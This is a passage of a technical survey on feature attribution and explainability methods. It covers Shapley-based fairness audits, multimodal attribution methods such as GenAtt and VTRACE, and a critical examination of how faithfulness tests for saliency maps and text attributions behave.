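Suppose a bank's model assigns a 30% risk of default to everyone in district 1 and 10% to everyone in district 2, and doesn't use ethnicity. Two ethnic groups, A and B, are the same size, but 80% of group A lives in district 1, compared with 20% of group B. The table shows the exact scores for a member of group A in district 1, whose predicted risk is 10 percentage points above the average.

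| Column | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| District | +10 | +7 |
| Ethnic group | 0 | +3 |

The conditional score shows that people in group A tend to have a higher predicted risk. In the file, their average is 26%, compared with 14% for group B. This doesn't show that the model uses ethnicity. The auditor can partly check whether it does by comparing people within one district, where both groups get the same predictions. But if everyone in group A lived in district 1 and everyone in group B in district 2, this check would be impossible. A model that used only the district and one that used only ethnicity would then produce the same file.

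As with body mass index in the mortality model, conditional methods can score a protected attribute that wasn't among the model's inputs, if the auditor has a column for it. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) gives this as one reason cohort Shapley suits the COMPAS data, and adds that one can total the scores over a group such as all Black women. Mase and colleagues describe these scores as the extent to which race affected a person's prediction. That wording is too strong, since the scores measure association and would be the same whether the model used race or something correlated with it. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find features correlated with race.

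ExplainerPFN's score for ethnicity is harder to interpret. If it approximates a marginal value, it should be near zero in the first version of the example, even though the model puts group A at a disadvantage. In the second version, it would depend on the pretraining. A low score therefore doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, and a high score doesn't prove that the model uses ethnicity. Estimation errors can also make the score misleading. For one 35-year-old man in the health-insurance data, SHAP gave sex a strongly positive score and ExplainerPFN gave it a strongly negative one. Fonseca and Stoyanovich chose this row as an example of poor agreement, but an auditor without access to the model couldn't have detected the disagreement.

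Reporting how uncertain each score is would help. Marx et al. (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct a set of explanations that contains the true model's explanation with high probability. ExplainerPFN's buckets could serve a similar purpose, since a distribution split between 0 and 1 is more informative than a mean of 0.5. However, the distribution would still cover only the kinds of models used in pretraining.

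An auditor with access to the model can compute both marginal and conditional Shapley values, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does for four prediction tasks on US census data. If a protected attribute has a marginal score of zero but a clearly nonzero conditional score, this suggests that it influences predictions indirectly through other columns. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend ExplainerPFN only for triage when auditors lack access to the model, and warn that people could misuse its approximate scores as evidence of fairness or legal compliance.

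## Models that read images and text together

The models so far took one kind of input: patches, words or table cells. A model that answers questions about pictures takes two, and we may want to know how much its answer "two dogs" depends on each patch and each word of the question. If we used one method for the picture and another for the question, we couldn't compare their scores because they would have different scales. A picture may also have hundreds of patches and the question only ten words, so every patch can have a small score even if the answer depends mainly on the picture. And because the model mixes the two inputs, part of a word's score may reflect information from the picture.

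Shapley values offer a common scale, because they measure every token's effect on the same output. In *MM-SHAP* (2022), Parcalabescu and Frank estimated them for patches and words together and computed the image's share of the total:

$$\text{image share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{patches}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{words}} |\phi_j|}$$

If two patches score 0.3 and −0.1 and two words score 0.5 and 0.1, the image's share of the total absolute score is 40%. Absolute values keep opposite scores from canceling, but summing them also adds up estimation noise, which could favor whichever input has more tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank kept the numbers of patches and text tokens similar. This usually meant cutting the image into 16 patches, which are so coarse that they show little about where the evidence is.

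### Four relevance maps

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) introduced GenAtt, the gradient-weighted attention method used as a baseline in earlier sections. GenAtt is designed for models such as LXMERT, which processes text and images in separate streams. Some of LXMERT's layers apply self-attention within a stream, and others apply cross-attention, in which tokens from one stream supply the queries and tokens from the other supply the keys and values.

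GenAtt keeps four maps. $R^{tt}$ records how much each word depends on each word, and $R^{ii}$ does the same for patches. $R^{ti}$ records how much each word depends on each patch, and $R^{it}$ records how much each patch depends on each word. At the start, every token depends only on itself, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ are identity matrices and the other two maps are zero.

Each attention layer then updates the maps. Let $\bar A$ be its gradient-weighted attention, averaged over heads. For self-attention among the words,

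$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A R^{ti}$$

The second rule is needed because a word that takes content from another word also takes what that word had absorbed from the picture. When words take content from patches through cross-attention, the rules are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^\top \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{it}$$

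The factor $\bar R^{ii}$ extends a patch's credit to other patches already mixed into it, and $\bar R^{tt}$ does the same for words. The bar marks a normalization that subtracts the identity matrix, rescales each row to sum to 1 and adds the identity back. The rules for patches mirror these.

In a small example, a model reads two words and two image patches and predicts from the final vector of word 1, which serves as the class token.

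1. In an image layer, patch 1 takes content from patch 2 with a gradient-weighted attention of 0.2. This puts 0.2 in the first row of $R^{ii}$, and the normalization raises it to 1.
2. In a cross-attention layer, word 1 takes 0.3 from patch 1, and word 2 takes 0.1 from patch 2.
3. In a text layer, word 1 takes 0.5 from word 2, which adds half of word 2's row to word 1's row.

The last two steps change the word-to-patch map as follows:

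$$R^{ti} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.35 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives the patches scores of 0.30 and 0.35. Patch 2 scores higher, although word 1 never attended to it directly. Without the normalization, patch 2's score would be 0.11. The corresponding row of $R^{tt}$ gives the words scores of 1 and 0.5, but word 1 already had a score of 1 before any attention took place, while the patches started at zero. We can therefore compare scores among patches or among words, but not between a patch and a word.

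Other designs need fewer maps. VisualBERT puts patches and words in one list and uses only self-attention, so it needs one map. The object detector DETR has an encoder for the image and a decoder with one token for each possible object. Information passes from the image to the decoder but not back, so DETR needs three maps. Row $j$ of the decoder-to-image map shows which regions led to detection $j$.

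### Removal tests on LXMERT

Chefer and colleagues tested LXMERT on 10,000 questions about pictures, removing either image regions or words, and measured the area under its accuracy curve, in percent. "Earlier method" is the method they published in 2020.

| Method | Image, highest first (lower is better) | Image, lowest first (higher is better) | Text, highest first (lower is better) | Text, lowest first (higher is better) |
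|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |
| Last-layer attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Earlier method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| GenAtt | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |

GenAtt did best throughout, but its lead over the earlier method was under two points for images and almost zero for text. Rollout's word ranking was misleading, since removing its top words hurt the model less than removing its bottom ones. Replacing the more complex cross-attention rule with plain $\bar A$ also made little difference here, giving image scores of 50.57 and 62.18, one slightly better and one slightly worse. LXMERT receives only 36 regions from an object detector, so there is little mixing between patches to trace.

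The rule mattered more on DETR, where Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into object outlines. GenAtt's average precision was 13.1, compared with 11.5 for the simplified rule, 7.2 for the earlier method and 0.1 for rollout. They counted an outline as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5. The test measures localization, not faithfulness.

The table also suggests that LXMERT could answer many of the questions without the picture. The accuracy area stayed above 50% however they removed the image, but fell to 22% when they removed the most important words first.

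### VTRACE: following evidence through written reasoning

Most current image-text models put image patches and words in a single sequence and generate their answer one token at a time, often after some reasoning. An input token can therefore have a different attribution score for each token of the answer. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank computed a Shapley value for each pair of input and answer tokens. Shen's *GLIMPSE* (2025) used gradient-weighted attention to explain whole responses.

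Attribution is harder when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If a model writes that an officer is wearing a cap and then answers a question about the cap, the answer may draw mainly on that sentence. The image patches that show the cap then get little direct credit, even though the sentence came from them. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed VTRACE in *Tracing the Evidence* to pass the credit back to the input.

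VTRACE first computes a matrix $W$ of direct contributions from each token $i$ to each later token $j$:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\Bigl[\sum_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ji}\, \langle \tilde f_i, \Delta_j \rangle\Bigr]^+}{\|\Delta_j\|}$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight, $\Delta_j$ is everything the attention layer adds to token $j$, and $\tilde f_i$ is the vector that token $i$ passes on, minus the average for its kind of input. Subtracting the average removes whatever all patches, or all words, have in common. The inner product is large if $\tilde f_i$ points strongly in the direction of $\Delta_j$.

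The next step adds up all paths. With $\hat W$ for $W$ divided by its largest entry,

$$R = \hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because tokens contribute only to later tokens. Suppose a patch has a direct link of 0.02 to the answer and a link of 0.4 to the word "wearing", which has a link of 1 to the answer. Both paths together give 0.02 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.42. In the cap example, the patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

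A token's score is its total contribution to the chosen output tokens, multiplied by the sum of 1 and everything that flows into it from earlier tokens. A question word placed after the image can therefore also score higher because of image content that passes through it.

#### Calibrating patches against words

Finally, VTRACE puts the two kinds of scores on one scale. It replaces the image, the question or both with padding and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. It then divides the joint effect with a two-player Shapley value:

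$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\bigr)$$

and likewise for text. If the drops are 2 for the image, 4 for the text and 10 for both, the image gets 4 and the text gets 6. Suppose the uncalibrated scores add up to 1 for all patches and 9 for all words. VTRACE multiplies every patch score by 6, so that the totals become 6 and 9 and the image has its 40%. The order within each kind stays the same. An average patch will still rank below an average word if there are many more patches, which is reasonable because the image's effect is spread over more tokens.

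#### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on visual reasoning and mathematics questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. They kept each response fixed, blurred image patches or replaced words with padding, and tracked the response's probability. The table shows average insertion and deletion scores over the six benchmarks for VTRACE and four of its seven baselines. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, and FlashTrace follows credit through a limited number of reasoning steps.

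| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| Rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE did best on every benchmark with this model, for both right and wrong answers. It was not always best on other models. For example, rollout had a slightly higher image-only insertion score on one puzzle benchmark with InternVL3.5-8B.

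Most of the gain comes from adding up the paths. In an ablation, joint insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without the indirect paths, but only to 0.602 without calibration. The indirect paths also raised the image's share of the credit for the answer from 0.7% to 8.5% before calibration.

Both the calibration and the tests probably understate the role of the image. When Yuan and colleagues blur or replace the picture, the model still receives the reasoning it generated with the original picture. If that reasoning already mentions two dogs, the answer "two" remains likely without the image. Generating a new response would avoid this but would leave no fixed text to score. The matrix $W$ is also limited because it contains no gradient of the output. It shows which tokens fed into an answer but not why the model produced "two" rather than "three".

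### Measuring answers that ignore the picture

Image-text models sometimes answer from what is usually true. Asked about a blue banana, a model may still say that it is yellow. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used Shapley values to measure this tendency for each answer. The players are the words of the question and square groups of patches, while the answer instructions always stay in place. The value of a coalition $S$ is

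$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\varnothing) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ is the model's answer distribution without the image, $p_S$ is its distribution given the players in $S$, and $p_\varnothing$ is its distribution given none of them. A positive value means that the coalition moves the model toward its text-only answer.

Suppose the statement is "the banana is yellow". The model gives "true" a probability of 90% with the statement alone, 10% with both the statement and the picture, and 50% whenever the statement is missing. The statement alone has a value of 0.37, the picture alone 0, and both together −1.39. The Shapley values are −0.51 for the statement and −0.88 for the picture. Both are negative because the model reverses its text-only answer only when it has both inputs.

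The final measure, language prior bias (LPB), combines the average word score $\bar\phi_T$ with the average score of the patch groups $\bar\phi_V$:

$$\mathrm{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \bigl[\ln(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_V}) - \ln 2\bigr]$$

A low LPB means that the model moved away from its text-only answer. The bracket is supposed to reward a picture that moves the model away from this answer and to ignore one that doesn't. It seems to have contributed little, so the measure depends mostly on the word scores. The bracket differed from a sharp cutoff at zero by only 0.009 on average, which implies that $\bar\phi_V$ was typically only about 0.02 in size. By comparison, LPB averaged −0.16 across the nine models.

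#### Estimating the values

KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions took 23 seconds per question, even after Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side. They therefore trained an explainer, Seq2SHAP, on KernelSHAP estimates from 512 coalitions. Seq2SHAP takes as input the target model's hidden states from a middle layer and the distance between the full answer and the text-only answer. Each explanation needs two runs of the target model and one of the explainer, which take 0.13 seconds in total.

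Seq2SHAP's LPB, a single number per question, had a correlation of 0.99 with KernelSHAP's on two datasets. The correlation does not measure agreement on individual token scores. KernelSHAP with only 200 coalitions did slightly better and took 3.3 seconds.

#### What LPB predicts

The main test used VLind-Bench-LP, a set of pictures that contradict common sense, each paired with a statement to judge true or false. Across nine models from four families, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. LPB separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.835. Its rank correlation with correctness was −0.57 overall and ranged from −0.17 to −0.73 within individual models.

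Much of this follows from the benchmark's design: the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a model that sticks to it will usually be wrong too. On two sets of ordinary yes-or-no questions, the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 0.63 and 0.64. Comparing LPB with the distance between the full and text-only answers would show how much the Shapley values add. That distance is a natural baseline because it also takes just two runs.

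Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also tried to lower LPB. Adding LPB to the training loss raised accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP by an average of 4.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, with gains in seven of eight models. They also searched for a prompt prefix with low LPB for each of 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly. The prefixes they found corrected 113 answers, while a fixed neutral prefix corrected 7. But each question has only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. The search did not include questions the model had answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers would become wrong.

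### What the methods explain and what they remove

| | What it explains | Runs of the target model | How it removes input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAtt | One class score or one detected object | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Removes nothing |
| VTRACE | Any part of a written response, or all of it | 4 forward passes, 3 of them for calibration | Replaces tokens with padding |
| LPB with KernelSHAP | The choice between answer options, relative to the text-only answer | 1,500 forward passes | Masks attention |
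| LPB with Seq2SHAP | The same | 2 forward passes, plus the explainer | Masks attention, during training only |

VTRACE took 0.26 seconds to explain a whole response, only slightly longer than the 0.24 seconds it took for a single span, because it computes its matrix only once. For about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 GB of memory, while AttnLRP used 87 GB. Its time isn't comparable with Seq2SHAP's because the hardware and image sizes differed.

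We can check a method for removing images by comparing its effect with that of running the model on the question alone, since the question is still a complete text. There is no similar check for removing words, because without the question the model has nothing to answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues ran the image check on 100 questions with Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows how far the answers were from those of a true text-only run.

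| How they removed the image | Distance from the text-only answer |
|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.37 |
| Average image vector | 1.38 |
| Padding vector | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Gray image | 3.27 |

A model still receives an image when the picture is blurred or grayed out, and it may respond as if the object in question were missing. VTRACE uses padding for calibration but blurring in its tests, so the image share it estimates may not match the image's effect in the test. The choice of removal method mattered less for LPB. The absolute values shifted, but all six methods ranked the questions similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with attention masking.

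Such extensive tests have been rare. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews explanations of attention-based models with several inputs or generated outputs, in papers published from January 2020 to January 2024. It counts 81 uses of an evaluation method in 52 studies. Of these uses, 47 were qualitative, such as checking whether a few heatmaps looked sensible, and only three were quantitative studies with human raters.

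Kibria and colleagues classed 18 as tests of faithfulness, but their category is broader than the one used here. It includes scores such as BLEU, which compares a generated explanation with a reference text and doesn't show what the model relied on. They describe tests that remove input in order of importance for only two studies, the GenAtt study and one of a later variation on GenAtt. None of the objective measures they found captured how the different inputs interact.

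## Do the tests of faithfulness work?

Researchers mostly use three kinds of quantitative evidence to support an attribution method: removal tests, agreement with Shapley values, and agreement with object outlines or human marks.

Removal tests, such as deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation, hide parts of the input and record how the target model's output changes. They can expose an attribution that highlights parts the model ignores. But the result depends on how the tester hides the parts, because a model may react to a gray square itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. Removal tests also favor explainers trained on removal, especially those trained on the test itself, as AHA is.

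Agreement with Shapley values shows how accurately a fast method estimates an exactly defined quantity, but not whether that quantity is the right one. For the table with two identical columns, marginal and conditional Shapley values differ, and either could serve as the reference. Computing the reference also requires running the model on partial inputs, so it has the same weaknesses as removal. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues recommend Shapley agreement and conservation over faithfulness correlation, because hiding a region barely changes the output of a modern vision transformer. But they computed their Shapley values by hiding regions from the same kind of model, so the same objection applies to their reference.

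Comparisons with outlines or human marks measure plausibility. Covert and colleagues left them out of their evaluation of ViT Shapley because they test an attribution against what a model should depend on rather than what it does. These comparisons are more informative when researchers plant the evidence themselves, as in the sunglasses model that learned to rely on a white circle. The researchers had good reason to expect this, so a map that missed the circle was probably wrong.

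### Thirteen methods on eight vision models

Nishankar and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark tests whether a method that does well on one model also does well on others. It covers 13 methods and eight pretrained image classifiers, from the convolutional ResNet-50 to transformers with windowed or linear attention. The images come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and every method explains the model's predicted class. The table shows scores for 11 of the methods on a version of the Pointing Game in which the highest-scoring pixel only has to fall inside a box around the object.

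| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
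| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
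| LIME | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The other two methods, rollout and AttnLRP, ran only on ViT-B/16, where they scored 0.64 and 0.83. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the class probability falls.

A method's rank on one model is a poor guide to its rank on another. The average rank correlation between two models is 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it is only 0.17. Grad-CAM ties for first on ResNet-50 with a score of 0.98 but comes last on EfficientViT-B2 with 0.55. A developer who picks a method because it worked on a convolutional network could therefore end up with one of the worst methods for a newer transformer.

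The scores are less impressive than they look, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and a random point scores 0.61. Most of the objects are also near the center, so any map that peaks there will score well. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues included a control that puts a blurry spot in the middle of every picture, whatever the picture shows. This control came close to a perfect pointing score and beat every real method on two measures of overlap with the object.

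The benchmark therefore also reports a stricter measure, the share of a map's total score, or energy, that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map gets 0.18. Nishankar and colleagues computed this share for the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and none exceeded 0.60 on any model. On Swin-B, where Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score, its energy share was 0.51. VarGrad beat Grad-CAM on three of the eight models and tied on two, so Grad-CAM's apparent lead came largely from the boxes. But a low share isn't necessarily a fault in the map, since the classifier may be using the background.

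A further test measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Rollout was the most stable method, scoring 0.09 (lower is better), but its maps were nearly flat, and a constant map would be perfectly stable. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when all tokens attend to each other, so a few images produce enormous changes. In a rerun on 100 images, its median score on ViT-B/16 was 2.0 and its worst was 523. Ordinary Grad-CAM's score on ViT-B/16 also depended on the software, at 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

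More computation did not lead to better pointing scores. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds per image, Grad-CAM 27, Integrated Gradients 480, RISE 670, LIME about 1,500 and occlusion 11,000.

The number of images behind these results is uncertain. The benchmark reports 1,000, but the HiLRP paper, which prints most of the same pointing scores, reports 100 for the full comparison. All 33 scores in the columns for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, which would always happen with 50 images but would be an extraordinary coincidence with 1,000. The number matters when scores are close. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is clearly below the random score of 0.61 if it comes from 1,000 images, but not if it comes from 100. Its fall from 0.98 is too large to be chance in either case.

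### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

The two papers share a lead author but explain this failure differently. According to the HiLRP paper, Grad-CAM needs a grid of features at the end of the network, and EfficientViT's linear attention leaves none. For the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 × 7 grid there, the same size as in Swin and PVT, which rules out the HiLRP paper's explanation.

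They did find that EfficientViT's grid was flatter than Swin's. Over 20 images, the standard deviation of feature strength across positions was 29% of the mean, compared with 56% for Swin. They argue that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, so the features no longer show where the object is. Grad-CAM, they argue, then produces a sharp peak in the wrong place. The benchmark supports the claim that the peak is sharp, because Grad-CAM's maps were more concentrated on EfficientViT than on any other model. This also contradicts the HiLRP paper's description of those maps as nearly uniform.

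The rest of the argument is plausible but unproven. Access to the whole image can't be enough to break Grad-CAM, because every patch in ViT-B/16 has that access and Grad-CAM still scores 0.93 on that model. It scores 1.00 on MobileViT-v2, which normalizes over the whole image. The benchmark used only one fixed layer per model, so running Grad-CAM on earlier layers of EfficientViT would show whether the location is lost throughout the network or only at the end.

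### Why faithfulness correlation was 0.7 in one study and zero in another

Faithfulness correlation measures how well the total scores of random subsets of features correlate with the effects of removing those subsets. In the ViT Shapley study, the correlation was about 0.70 for most methods on ImageNette. In the benchmark, the averages for all methods and models lie between −0.072 and 0.085. The two studies set up the test very differently.

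| | ViT Shapley study | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Amount removed | 0 to 196 of 196 patches | 224 of 50,176 pixels |
| Random subsets per image | 1,000 | 20 |
| Classifier | Fine-tuned on masked images | Used as released |
| Negative scores | Kept for some methods | Made positive for all methods |

The benchmark removes 224 scattered pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image. This hardly changes the prediction, so the scores have little to correlate with. With only 20 subsets, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$ when the true correlation is zero, which is almost exactly the spread that Nishankar and colleagues observed between images.

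Averaging over many images should cancel most of this noise. With 1,000 images, averages of pure noise would typically be 0.007 from zero. The actual averages are about 0.03 from zero, as expected from pure noise with 50 to 60 images. If the sample was 1,000 images, some of the correlations are real but tiny. Either way, the faithfulness test doesn't separate the methods. A statistical comparison of the methods' ranks across the eight models gave a p-value of 0.57, so the results are compatible with all the methods being equally good.

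The high values in the ViT Shapley study are not much more informative, because that study varied the number of patches removed, and removing more raises both the total score and the drop in output. Suppose removing each of four patches lowers the output by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and these effects add up. A bad attribution scores the same patches 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which reverses their order. If we always remove two patches, the correlation between total score and drop in output is −1, as it should be. But if we draw the number of removed patches evenly from zero to four, the correlation is +0.88.

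The test's score can therefore depend more on the classifier than on the attribution method. When Covert and colleagues repeated the test on four sizes of ViT, from smallest to largest, rollout scored 0.66, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.42. On each model, most other methods scored about the same as rollout. Covert and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for subsets of a fixed size, from 14 to 182 patches, which avoids the problem. ViT Shapley still did best overall, and its advantage was clearest on smaller subsets.

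The HiLRP paper attributes the near-zero correlations to the robustness of modern vision transformers to missing regions, but the amount removed and the number of subsets better explain why they were so much lower than the correlations of about 0.70 in the ViT Shapley study. Robustness can't be the main reason, because the correlations were just as close to zero on ResNet-50, which isn't a transformer, and the ViT Shapley classifier had been fine-tuned to cope with missing patches.

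The benchmark included a second removal test, the faithfulness estimate, which removes 448 features at a time in order of their scores. It came closer to separating the methods, with a p-value of 0.055 after correction for multiple tests. But its results changed from model to model: Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

### Comparing groups of equal size

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed a removal test that keeps the amount removed constant. Their salience-guided faithfulness coefficient sorts the pixels by score and divides them into groups of equal size. It removes one group at a time and records the drop in the output. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score also causes the larger drop, the difference between the two groups' scores counts in favor of the attribution,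 and otherwise it counts against it. With $s_i$ for the score of group $i$, numbered from the highest score down, and $\Delta_i$ for the drop it causes,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the output by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ranked above the other two, so its score differences from them, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The second group is wrongly ranked above the third, so their difference, 0.2, is subtracted. The coefficient is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2) / 1.0 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1.

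Unlike deletion and insertion, this test takes the sizes of the scores into account, so it penalizes a wrong order only slightly if the attribution gave the two groups nearly equal scores. Wu and colleagues reported that existing tests often failed to distinguish established methods from random scores, while their coefficient could. But the test still shows the model altered images, and because it removes one group at a time, it misses evidence present in two groups at once.

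### Randomizing the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and tested whether the attribution map changed. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the model learned. Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces sharp outlines of objects. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

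The check needs no removal and no outlines, and the blurry spot that did well on the overlap measures would fail it. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong both times. Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP passes, which shows that its maps depend on the trained weights but not that they describe those weights correctly.

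Learned explainers need a different version of the randomization check. ViT Shapley's explainer and single-pass AHA receive only the image and the class, so randomizing the target model after they are trained wouldn't change their maps. A fair test would train a new explainer on the randomized model and compare its maps with the original explainer's. If both highlighted the same objects, the explainer would be recognizing objects rather than explaining the model.

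### Removing words

The standard removal tests for text are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $T$ is the set of highest-scored words, $N$ is the full text and $v$ is the model's output for its prediction,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the predicted probability, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to keep it up. The two can disagree when a text repeats its evidence. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if either word is present and 0.5 if neither is. An attribution that selects only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0, because "brilliant" is still there when "superb" is removed. Selecting both words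 raises comprehensiveness to 0.4.

Both tests need a cutoff for the highest-scored words, and both create fragments unlike normal text. The researchers who introduced ReAGent therefore proposed softer versions in 2024. Each score has to lie between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of keeping that token. The test replaces the vectors of all other tokens with zeros and measures how far the model's distribution over the next token moves. With $D_{\text{keep}}$ for this distance, $D_{\text{remove}}$ for the distance when each score is instead the probability of removal, and $D_0$ for the distance when the whole input is blank,

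$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

In these versions, higher is better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in this design. A method that gives words higher attribution scores overall keeps more words in one test and removes more in the other, so it does better in both even if it ranks the words poorly. On movie reviews with the language model Llama, most established methods kept an average of 17 to 21 words and had soft sufficiency scores between 0.05 and 0.09. Random attribution scores kept 80 words and did better, reaching 0.13.

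To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.34 without changing their order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and report the area under the resulting curve. Normally the model recomputes its attention for the altered text. In a second version, they freeze the attention weights at their original values, so that only the content of the tokens changes.

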